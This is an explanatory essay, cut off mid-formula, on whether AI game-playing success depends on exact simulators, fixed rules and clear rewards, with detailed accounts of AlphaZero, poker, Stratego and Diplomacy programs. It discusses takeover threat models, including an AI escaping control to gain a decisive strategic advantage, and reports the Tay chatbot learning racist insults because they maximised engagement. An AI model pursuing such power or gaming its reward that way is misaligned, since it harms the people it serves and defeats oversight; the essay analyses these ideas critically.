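# Does superhuman game play depend on exact simulators, fixed rules and clear rewards?

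## What is the objection from simulators, rules and rewards?

Since 1997, AI systems have overtaken the best human players of chess, Go, poker and Stratego, a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces. Most of these systems learned by playing enormous numbers of games against copies of themselves. Some writers think these victories preview what a machine much more intelligent than people would do in a war or a struggle for political power. The objection from simulators, rules and rewards is that games suited these systems unusually well, because a computer can reproduce a game exactly with very little computation, the rules stay fixed, and nobody disputes who won. War and politics lack all three conditions, so on this view, victories at games reveal little about who would win a real conflict.

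A Go program that loses a game can go back to the sixtieth move, play something else, see how that game ends, and repeat this a million times. Losing uses up nothing but electricity. The American government had only one attempt when it discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in October 1962. John F. Kennedy and his advisers considered an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade, chose the blockade, and had to live with the result. Because nobody can go back and order an air strike instead, scholars have not settled in sixty years what one would have led to.

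### Learning to play noughts and crosses

Suppose a program has to learn noughts and crosses without human advice. Each complete game is an *episode*, at the end of which the program receives a *reward* of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. The program's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick a square in each position. The policy starts out random, and training changes it to increase the average reward.

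The reward arrives only when the game is over, so the program needs some way to work out which moves deserved the credit. Many systems use a *value function*, an estimate of how well things will turn out from a given position. For noughts and crosses this can be a table with one number for each of the few thousand possible positions. Finished games have their reward as their value, and every other position starts at 0. After each move, the program shifts the value of the earlier position, s, a little way toward the value of the later one, s′:

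V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is a small fraction that sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.1, the value of the position just before a winning move rises from 0 to 0.1 after one game. The next time play passes from an earlier position into that one, the earlier position's value rises from 0 to 0.01. Over thousands of games, the final results affect the values of positions closer and closer to the opening, and a program that always moves to the position with the highest value comes to play well. Go has far too many positions for a table, so Go programs use a neural network (a formula with millions of adjustable numbers) to estimate the values of positions they have never encountered.

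These games are played in a *simulator*, a program that takes a position and a move and returns what comes next. A simulator for noughts and crosses needs only a few lines of code to place the mark and check the eight rows, columns and diagonals for three in a row. This simulator is exact, meaning that it always returns the true next position and result, so practice in it is the same as real play. The learner also needs an opponent. In *self-play*, the opponent is a copy of the learner that improves as the learner does.

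A simulator also makes *tree search* possible, which means planning by trying out sequences of moves and replies before making a move. Tic-tac-toe has nine first moves, eight replies to each, and so on, for at most 362,880 sequences. A laptop can check them all and show that neither side can force a win. Go has far too many sequences for that, so programs follow the promising branches and use the value function to evaluate the positions where they stop.

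A program that isn't given the rules could still learn to predict the result of an action from the board before and after each move. It could learn that marks stay where they are, that the opponent adds one, and that three in a row ends the game. A learned predictor like this is called a *world model*, and a program can practise inside it as it would in a simulator. The risk is *model error*, the gap between what the model predicts and what would really happen. If no game in the training data ended on a diagonal, the model may predict that play continues after three crosses on a diagonal. A policy trained inside that model would leave the diagonals unguarded and lose even to a beginner.

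Researchers still train game-playing programs with a simulator, self-play and a reward based only on winning or losing. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, applied this method to an online war game in which players see only part of the map. Their simulator runs more than 40 million steps of the game per second on a single graphics chip. After seven days of training on four chips, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

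### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the objection runs as follows.

1. AI systems reached superhuman skill at games because three conditions held: they could practise in an exact and cheap simulator, the rules never changed, and the reward was unambiguous.
2. Real conflicts, whether military or political, lack all three conditions.
3. So results from games do not show that superior intelligence wins real conflicts.

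The missile crisis illustrates the second premise. Kennedy had no program that could predict how Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would respond to an air strike. No rule book listed the legal moves, and the settlement came to involve American missiles in Turkey, far from Cuba. The score is also debatable, because the Soviet missiles left Cuba but Khrushchev got an American promise not to invade.

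The game-playing systems all had these conditions, but this does not show that they needed them, as the word "because" in the first premise implies. Perhaps a system could learn without an exact simulator but would need more resources, in which case the argument proves less than it seems to. The step to the conclusion also assumes that a system could not learn to reason about something else and apply that ability to a war.

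The objection predates the first program to beat a Go champion. Whitby (2000) wrote that the analogy between chess and a machine takeover requires a closed world, prescribed rules of movement and a motive to play. Whitby argued that reality differs on all three points, which makes a takeover less than inevitable. The journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed the same analogy in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (Understanding AI, 2025), writing that chess players see the whole board and that the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. A reader commented that it is fairly easy to tell who is winning at any point in a chess game, which is what a value function has to estimate.

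### What depends on it

The objection matters because of a claim about *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that its holder could dominate the world and dictate its future. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a version that is easier to check. The holder must be able to keep developing its own technology while stopping everyone else from developing anything stronger, and must plausibly be willing to do so, which rules out a weapon its owner would never use.

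Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a state might gain such an advantage by building superintelligence first, or that the AI might escape control and gain it for itself. Fear of a rival state gaining the advantage could be dangerous even if the advantage never materialised. They point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Cuba, and suggest that a government might take that risk again rather than let a rival pull decisively ahead.

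Anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage needs to explain how intelligence turns into power, and games offer the clearest available example of a more capable mind beating a less capable one. Lee, reviewing Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complains that they draw on chess repeatedly. But games are only one of the arguments for a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to control a superintelligence to gorillas trying to control people, which involves no simulator. Pimpale lists several doubts about a decisive advantage that don't concern games either: a new weapon may take costly physical experiments to build, an army may struggle to use it, the victim may still be able to retaliate, and the secrets behind the lead may leak. If the objection from simulators succeeds, it weakens one argument for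 superintelligent conquest, and the others have to be judged separately.

### Three conclusions that people run together

Lee's review shows how easily this discussion mixes separate claims. Within a few paragraphs, he argues that chess is a poor model for the real world, that wars and elections may be too complex for anyone to understand and control perfectly, and that progress often has to wait for real-world experience. Each claim needs its own evidence.

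The most modest of these claims is that game results are *poor evidence*. It concerns only what one may infer from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Someone can accept it and still expect a superintelligence to win a war, on other grounds. No AI result in further board games would count against it.

A far bolder claim is that superhuman strategic skill *cannot be learned at all*, because wars and societies are too unpredictable for any mind to master. If that were true, an AI could not gain a decisive advantage by outplaying everyone else. One clear case of an AI that reliably outdid human strategists in real conflicts would refute the claim. Lee's wording makes a weaker claim, since "perfectly" sets a very high bar. An AI at war with people would only have to predict the war better than they did, by enough to matter. Barak and Edelman, in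 *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, also stop short of claiming impossibility, and argue that chaos brings diminishing returns to strategic cleverness.

Another view is that the skill *can be learned, but slowly and by other means*. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a general version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a talk on his work with Sayash Kapoor. He argues that most tasks are unlike chess, where a shortage of computation holds people back. In medical research, for example, the shortage is of knowledge. He says AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. Applied to conflict, this argument implies that a machine that could learn war only by taking part in wars would need years, during which its opponents would also be watching and learning. The relevant evidence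 is how much real experience AI systems need and whether anything can replace it.

### Two early statements

Joshua Sokol interviewed AI researchers for Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), two months after DeepMind announced AlphaZero. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, told him that all the famous results came from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". Her robots could learn basic physics in simulation, but the simulations missed the details of touching a surface, so the robots still had to practice screwing on bottle caps with real bottles. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, stressed that an estimated model of an environment differs greatly from a true one, especially where reality is complex, a problem known as model error.

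Sokol discussed rewards at as much length as simulators. AlphaZero's reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A self-driving car has to deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and give proper weight to human life, and somebody has to turn all of that into a score. A simple score can also reward the wrong behaviour. Microsoft built its 2016 chatbot Tay to engage people, and according to the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, Tay learned to use racist insults because they did this best. Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

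The people Sokol interviewed were discussing engineering, not war or conquest, and they hardly mentioned changes to the rules. They also didn't think the obstacles were permanent. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, expected self-play to become more important and suggested using it to train dialogue systems. The article therefore supports the claim that games are poor evidence and, to some extent, the claim that learning elsewhere is slower, but it doesn't support the idea that AI could never learn such skills.

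In 2021, the neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel addressed conquest directly in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*. He grants, for the sake of argument, a machine a hundred times smarter than a human at every kind of problem people work on, but says that even a weak chess player would beat it if the machine had only its king and pawns. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time, he thinks a thirty-second head start would probably be enough for great human players to win consistently. Hoel argues that intelligence often counts for less as strategy games grow more complex, because small disturbances grow until they spoil predictions, the data needed for prediction run short, and numbers, positions and resources matter more.

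Hoel calls the last game in the series Conquer the World. A lone agent starts with whatever it has and must subdue every nation without dying. Hoel compares this to a StarCraft match in which the machine begins with a single drone and humanity's bases already cover the map. He asks how an agent that cannot predict next week's weather could win.

A later essay, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI*, gives numbers for the chess version. It places AlphaZero at about 3,500 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and a typical grandmaster at about 2,500. If each pawn is worth about 200 points, losing a queen would lower AlphaZero's rating to about 1,500, and the grandmaster should win easily. The essay reports no such match to test this estimate.

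Hoel's argument does not depend on how a machine learns. The lone drone in Conquer the World would still be alone whether it learned strategy with an exact simulator or without one. He grants that the machine could have the skill but denies that skill would be enough, so starting resources are a separate issue from the three conditions. He says that there is no way to win Conquer the World *consistently*, and later, more strongly, he calls it absurd to think that a lone entity could ever win a war against humanity, however intelligent it was. A commenter responded to the word "consistently" by pointing out that Genghis Khan and Alexander had both been in a position to conquer the world, though each had started out as a prince.

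## How do exact simulators turn self-play into superhuman skill?

The objection's first premise is that AI became superhuman at games *because* it had exact simulators, fixed rules and clear rewards. Go is a good test of this because DeepMind described its Go programs in detail and rebuilt them several times with different ingredients. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Each turn offers about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 turns.

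Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) introduced AlphaGo, the first of these programs, in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Both versions learned from human games before playing against themselves. Their successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go.

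### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that takes a board position s and produces two outputs. The first, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each move, that proposes what to play. The second, v, is a value between −1 and +1 that estimates who will win. Before training, the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) are random, so its proposals and values are useless.

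The program doesn't simply play the most probable move. It first runs a tree search of 1,600 trials, each of which follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. At every step along the line, the search takes the move a with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) = k · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average value of earlier trials that played a from s, from the viewpoint of the player making the move. P(s, a) is the network's probability for a, and N(s, a) is the number of earlier trials that played it. The sum under the square root counts the earlier trials of all moves from s, and the constant k sets how much the search explores. U is therefore large for moves with a high probability but few trials, and it shrinks as a move is tried more often. At the end of the line of moves,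 the network evaluates the new position, and the search adds the result to the average of every move along the line. If the game is over by then, the search uses the true result under the rules instead of the network's evaluation.

Suppose the player to move has three options, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With k set to 1, five trials might go like this:

| Trial | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Value found |
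|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.7 |
| 3 | −0.02 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.17 | B | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | B | +1 |

All the scores start at zero, and the tie is broken in favour of A, the move with the highest probability, so the first trial follows A. The position after A looks slightly favourable. The second trial follows A again and continues to the opponent's reply, which turns out to be strong. A's average drops to −0.3, so its next score is −0.3 + 0.6 × √2 / 3 ≈ −0.02. B's score is 0.3 × √2 ≈ 0.42, so the search switches to B. The fifth trial reaches the end of a game that the player has won, and the simulator returns exactly +1.

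The search has now tried A twice, B three times and C never. Dividing these counts by five gives the search probabilities π of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The network gave A the highest probability, but after five trials the search gives B the highest.

For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks moves at random in proportion to π, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the most-tried move. The same network plays the other side. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, and the program stores s, π and z for every position. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce a quantity called the loss:

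l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad predictions of the winner, and the second penalises proposals that differ from the search result. The third slightly penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its examples. If the network had valued the example position at 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first term would be (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second would be −(0.4 log 0.6 + 0.6 log 0.3) ≈ 0.93, and would fall to about 0.67 if the proposal matched the search exactly. Training therefore raises the value of this position and shifts probability from A to B. The next search from a similar position favours B from the start and can use its trials to look for a better move.

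The search usually finds stronger moves than the network proposes, so the network has a slightly better player to imitate even as it improves. Three hours into training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its play reflected the fundamentals of territory and of which groups of stones survive. By 70 hours, its games were balanced, with several battles going on at once.

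### What each condition contributes

Most obviously, the simulator lets a program practice a great deal. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports how many games AlphaZero played, using 800 trials per move.

| Program | Game | Self-play games | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | Go | 4.9 million | 3 days |
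| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | Go | 29 million | 40 days |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 44 million | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero | Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, first version | Go | 21 million | 34 hours |

The chess run averaged more than 1,300 games a second. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many games as the whole run. Silver, Hubert and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's TPUs (chips designed for neural networks) to generate the games and 16 newer ones to train the network, as they report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the final account of AlphaZero. The Go program they describe there trained for 13 days. For AlphaGo Zero, 64 graphics chips trained the network, and the finished program played on one machine with four TPUs.

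The simulator also makes the lookahead correct. AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, to tell when a game had ended, and to score it. Even the shorter AlphaGo Zero run, at 1,600 trials a move and 150 moves a game, examined something like a trillion positions. The network's evaluations of those positions contain errors, but Silver and colleagues point out that these tend to cancel because the search averages over many evaluations. If the simulator wrongly allowed some capture, the resulting errors would not cancel, because every line containing that capture would be wrong in the same direction. The search would also give the capture more and more trials because it looked so good.

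Fixed rules keep old experience valid. AlphaGo Zero drew its training positions from its latest 500,000 games, and dropped older games only because better players had replaced those that generated them. A small rule change could have made all the stored games unreliable. For example, White won one game from the seventieth hour by half a point. If the points White receives for moving second had been reduced by one, Black would have won, and every position stored from that game would have been labeled with the wrong result.

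The clear reward lets a program label the winners of millions of games without human judgment. Under the usual human rules of Go, however, the score isn't well defined if play stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territories, as often happens in badly played training games. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo Zero under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which give any final position a score, and used Chinese rules for its matches.

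The result of a game can be misleading about a position within it. If a player blunders away a winning position, training will count that position as lost. Enough examples will average this out, but they have to come from separate games. When Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's value network on positions from complete human games, it memorised who had won each game. Its average squared error was 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones. They fixed this by having AlphaGo play itself and taking 30 million positions, each from a different game. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. People had recorded far too few games for this, but the simulator could produce as many as needed.

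### Why playing against oneself is safe

In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, a theorem guarantees that a program that practises only against itself will not be helpless against an unfamiliar style, provided that training reaches an equilibrium.

Write R(π₁, π₂) for the first player's average reward when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem:

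max over π₁ of min over π₂ of R(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of R(π₁, π₂)

On the left, the first player commits to a policy and the second picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player commits first. By the theorem, the order makes no difference, so every such game has a single value that the first player can guarantee and the second can stop them from exceeding. Rock paper scissors has a value of 0, and either player can secure it by choosing each option with probability one third.

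*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) explains why self-play can find policies that are safe against any opponent in two-player zero-sum games. An equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by departing alone, and in these games the equilibrium policies are exactly the ones that guarantee the game's value. If that value is w to the first player, it is −w to the second, so a program that uses equilibrium policies and plays both sides equally often gets at least zero on average against any opponent. If two copies of a program reach a point where neither could do better against the other, they have found such policies. This holds for games with hidden information too, including Stratego. However, the guarantee is only against losing on average, so someone who plays rock paper scissors at random will only break even against an opponent who always plays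 rock.

Self-play doesn't always reach that point. In rock paper scissors, if each copy learns the best reply to the other's last policy, play cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Schmid constructs an example in which such a cycle never ends, even though the players can see everything. The original AlphaGo trained against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from specialising against the latest one. AlphaGo Zero trained against its best version so far and still improved smoothly. But a trained network only approximates an equilibrium, and a clever opponent may exploit its errors. Zhou and Riis (2022) note in *Impartial Games* that researchers have found such attacks on KataGo, a powerful public Go program built on AlphaZero's principles.

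With more than two players, or with interests in common, the guarantee disappears even at an exact equilibrium. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and both want to avoid a crash. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. A program that has learned to keep left by practising with its own copies will crash into a driver who has learned to keep right. In games with three or more players, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy, two players can also combine against a third. The two cases are closely related mathematically, because any game with shared interests becomes zero-sum if we add a dummy player who makes no moves and whose payoff offsets the others' total.

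The Cuban missile crisis was partly like the meeting of the two drivers, because Kennedy and Khrushchev each wanted to come out ahead but neither wanted a nuclear war. Even with a perfect simulator, a policy that had reached equilibrium against copies of itself would have had no guarantee of doing well against Khrushchev.

### The three conditions were not sufficient

Go had fixed rules and a clear winner long before AlphaGo, and it was never difficult to simulate. Two earlier programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, also learned from self-play but reached only a weak amateur level, according to Silver and colleagues. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on these methods, identifies the missing techniques as a form of tree search based on random sampling, which arrived in 2006, and deep neural networks, which researchers thought were too slow and inaccurate for games until about 2013. Before AlphaGo,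 Go programs had stayed at around the strong amateur level for years, and experts expected a program of grandmaster strength to take at least another decade.

Chess gives a cleaner comparison because Stockfish and AlphaZero both searched using the same exact rules. Stockfish, a champion chess program with a hand-built method of evaluating positions, examined 60 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined 60,000. Over 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, so its learned judgement more than made up for examining a thousandth as many positions.

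Nim has an exact simulator, fixed rules and a clear reward, but self-play still fails to master it. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can find the best move by hand by writing the heap sizes in binary and leaving the opponent with an even number of 1s in every column. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the winning move is to take the whole heap of 9.

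Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. With five heaps, its value estimates identified the right winner in about 90% of positions. This fell to a little over 60% with six heaps and close to 50% with seven, no better than chance, although the seven-heap game has only 645,120 positions. From the opening position of that game, a search of more than four million trials failed to pick out any of the three winning moves. Zhou and Riis attribute these failures to the network's difficulty in learning whether a count is odd or even. If even a small part of a Nim position is hidden, the rest gives no clue about who is winning, whereas most of a Go board usually gives a fair idea. Their runs were very small compared with DeepMind's, with 100 trials per move for the largest game and eight processors, so a bigger effort might do better. But a game can be easy to simulate, with fixed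 rules and a clear winner, and still be hard to learn by self-play.

Zhou and Riis also distinguish a *champion*, which wins from the normal starting position, from an *expert*, which finds the best move in any legal position. A champion can win by steering each game toward positions it has practised. This works well in Go, where every game begins with an empty board. Wars begin from many different positions, and governments often cannot choose which.

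### Were they necessary?

Training AlphaGo Zero "required" the accurate simulation of millions of games, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. That is true of AlphaGo Zero's method, but DeepMind's results show two ways to rely less on a simulator.

Human experience can replace some of the simulated practice. The original AlphaGo began by learning to predict human moves from 30 million positions played on an internet Go server, and got 57% of them right. Self-play then produced a network that beat the first one in more than 80% of games. Without search, the improved network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program that ran 100,000 simulations per move, while earlier networks trained only to imitate people had won 11%. However, AlphaGo's search worked better when the human-trained network proposed the moves,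 which Silver and colleagues attributed to people choosing a more varied set of promising moves.

With a simulator, AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go through self-play, without learning from human games. For comparison, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting what people would play, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games and then improved through self-play using AlphaGo Zero's methods, beat top professionals 60–0 online but lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11.

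A program can also play Go at roughly professional level without looking ahead during a match, though exact lookahead takes it to a level no human has reached. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the full AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185. Its network alone, playing the most probable move without any search, scored 3,055, just below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui and far below the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee. Similarly, a commander who cannot simulate the war in progress could still benefit from skills practised in simulation beforehand, if the simulation was good enough.

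The network without search had still learned from 29 million simulated games in which an exact search chose every move. None of these experiments trained a program on slightly wrong rules, rules that changed halfway through, or games whose winner was in dispute. They show how much a program gains from the three conditions, but not how much it could learn without them. DeepMind later addressed part of that question with MuZero, which looks ahead using a learned model instead of the rules.

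## Which game conditions has AI already learned to do without?

The objection concerns three conditions, but chess has at least nine features that help a program learn. Both players see everything on the board. There are only two players, and one's gain is the other's loss. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves. The players take turns, so the position doesn't change while they think, and they never need to talk. The program has the rules and an exact simulator, and it receives a clear result at the end of the game.

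War and politics meet none of these conditions. But since 2017, researchers have built strong programs for games that violate one or more of the first six: full information, two players, zero-sum payoffs, few moves, turn-taking and no communication between players.

### Hidden cards

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so the kind of search that AlphaZero used doesn't work. AlphaZero gives each position a value, but the value of a poker bet depends on what the player would have done with other cards. Suppose Anna and Ben have each put one chip into the pot. Ben holds a king. Anna is equally likely to hold an ace or a queen, and only she knows which. She can bet one more chip, and Ben must then match it or give up the pot. If she doesn't bet, the higher card wins.

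Anna should always bet with the ace. If she never bet with the queen, Ben would give up whenever she bet, so a bluff would always win the pot, but if she always bet with the queen, he would match every bet. At the equilibrium, she bluffs with one queen in three, so a quarter of her bets are bluffs. When Ben matches, he wins three chips a quarter of the time and loses one otherwise, which averages zero, the same as giving up. He matches two bets in three, so a bluff wins two chips a third of the time and loses one otherwise, which also averages zero. A search that considered only Anna's queen could not find these frequencies, because they depend on how she plays her aces.

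Poker programs find them with a method called *counterfactual regret minimisation*. The program plays against itself and calculates how much more it would have won with each action it could have taken. The running total for an action a is its regret, R(a), and the program next chooses a with probability

π(a) = max(R(a), 0) / Σ_b max(R(b), 0)

If the regrets for folding, calling and raising are −2, 1 and 3, the program stops folding, calls a quarter of the time and raises three quarters of the time. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the policies used during training approaches an equilibrium, even if the latest policy keeps cycling.

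Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm used a version of this method in Libratus, which played two-player Texas hold'em with no limit on bets. The game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so Libratus first solved a smaller version that treated similar hands and similar bets as identical. During a hand, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the current situation. Each night it also filled gaps in its strategy that its opponents' bets had exposed. Solving the smaller version didn't guarantee that Libratus would play well against a clever opponent. But in January 2017 it beat four leading specialists heavily over 120,000 hands, though they had 20 days to look for a weakness.

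Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus (2019) did without a second condition, having only two players. It played six-player poker, where the minimax guarantee no longer applies. Its training cost about $150 in cloud computing, and it beat groups of five professionals over 10,000 hands. But poker is an easy test of multiplayer play, because the rules forbid players to team up and most players fold early, often leaving only two in a hand.

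Each of these programs played only one kind of game. The Decoder points out that AlphaZero doesn't play poker and the poker program DeepStack doesn't play chess. DeepMind's Student of Games later played both kinds with one algorithm that combined search, self-play and game-theoretic reasoning.

### Real time and enormous choice

In StarCraft II, two players act simultaneously, and each sees only the areas near their own units. DeepMind estimated that a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because even random games of Go end with a winner, and it could learn something useful from them. In StarCraft, random orders almost never form a plan that helps the player ten minutes later.

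DeepMind therefore started AlphaStar on human games. A network learned to imitate the players in 971,000 recorded matches, and with this training alone it played better than 84% of ranked players. It then improved through self-play, with a penalty for straying far from human behaviour and an extra reward for trying opening plans taken from the recordings. DeepMind also trained some opponents purely to beat the current version of AlphaStar, which exposed weaknesses that ordinary self-play might have missed. In 2019 AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, ranking above 99.8% of active players on the game's European server, though it was not clearly better than the best professionals. Versions trained without human data did far worse.

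OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight in real time and see only part of the map, without using human games. Instead, it played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months. Besides rewarding it for winning, OpenAI's engineers gave it points for things like collecting gold and killing opponents. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. When OpenAI opened it to the public, it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games.

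These matches used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, the characters that players control. Each hero has its own abilities, and no two players in a match can pick the same hero. Seventeen heroes allow about 4.9 million pairings of one team against another, while 117 allow more than 20 quadrillion. OpenAI Five was therefore superhuman at a much narrower game than the one professionals play. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2020 program for a similar game, Honor of Kings, with handling more varied teams.

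Straka and colleagues trained a program to play the online war game Generals.io from wins and losses alone, without points for intermediate goals. It finished first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder. They halved the computation needed for each round of training by using only the moves that had turned out best compared with the program's predictions. Generals.io is far simpler than StarCraft, but it has hidden information, real-time play and a large choice of moves.

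### Forty hidden pieces

Stratego has much more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a flag, six bombs and soldiers of various ranks, and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an estimate of 10⁵³⁵ possible game states. Google DeepMind (2022) explained that poker techniques don't carry over because a Stratego game often takes hundreds of moves, and it isn't obvious how each one affects the result.

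DeepMind's first answer to Stratego, DeepNash, did not use search. It learned through self-play, with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The penalty damped cycling between strategies, as in rock paper scissors, so that training could settle. DeepMind then made the resulting policy the new reference and repeated the process, which brought the program closer to an equilibrium. DeepNash reached third place on Gravon, a Stratego website. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat and colleagues, 2022) quotes the former world champion Vincent de Boer, who played against DeepNash and expected it to do very well at a world championship, but the paper does not claim that it was better than the best humans.

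Ataraxos, a program built by developers from MIT, Carnegie Mellon, New York University and Stanford, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and 15 Dutch ones. It won 15, lost one and drew four. The developers published their results in *Nature* in September 2026. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* says the margin had no precedent at the highest level, where players have to take so many risks that matches are usually close. Niemeijer had the advantage of knowing that the program's strategy would stay the same throughout, so he could look for a weakness in one game and exploit it in the next.

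A central part of Ataraxos is a model that guesses what the hidden pieces are. The simplest guesses need only counting. Six of a player's 40 pieces are bombs, so if nothing else is known, a hidden piece has a 15% chance of being one. Bombs and the flag can't move, so a piece that has moved must be one of the other 33. Eight of those are scouts, so the chance that it is a scout rises from 20% to 24%. If it crosses several empty squares in one move, it must be a scout, because only scouts can do that. Other clues come from how players usually behave. A piece that advances on a known colonel is probably a general or a marshal, unless its owner is bluffing.

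A neural network can learn to weigh these clues from self-play. The computer plays both sides, so it can check each guess against the actual hidden piece and correct it. With good guesses, a program can look ahead again. It fills in the unknown pieces in several plausible ways, tries a move in each version of the board, and prefers moves that do well on average.

Even though Ataraxos guesses well, it still had to learn how often to bluff. Gabriele Farina, one of its developers, told Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, that "the more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it". Ars Technica reported in October 2026 that Ataraxos had played 163 million games against itself, using a fast simulator that its developers had built for the purpose. Zewe reports that it was far cheaper to train than its closest rivals.

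### Why self-play failed at Diplomacy

Diplomacy is the closest to politics of the games that AI systems have played well. Seven players each control a great power in Europe before the First World War, and a player wins by holding 18 of the 34 provinces that are supply centres. Before each turn, the players talk privately and can promise anything. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time.

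The rules for combat make allies valuable. Every army and fleet has the same strength, so one army attacking another alone achieves nothing. If a neighbouring unit supports the attack, the attackers outnumber the defender two to one and succeed. Another country can provide this support, but it doesn't have to. France and Germany can both gain by attacking England together, and either can gain more by betraying the other at the right moment. Players compete for a limited number of supply centres, but no two players' interests are completely opposed.

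Researchers first removed the talking from Diplomacy but kept the other rules. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained a program called DORA from scratch by self-play. It became superhuman at a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player version, DORA did poorly when it played among programs that had learned from human games, and those programs also did poorly when one of them played among copies of DORA.

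DORA learned its conventions by playing Diplomacy with copies of itself, then met players who followed different ones. Human players have many conventions. Those playing Italy and Austria, for example, often leave each other alone at the start, because an early war between them mostly helps their neighbours. Copies of DORA could settle on different habits that worked well among themselves. But a player who violates the local conventions looks dangerous or unreliable, and the other six can punish that. More self-play doesn't solve this problem, because nothing in the rules indicates which conventions people use.

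Facebook's researchers, by then at Meta, fixed it by anchoring the program to human play. They first trained a policy τ to imitate people. The program then chose a policy π that maximised

Σ_a π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ_a π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)]

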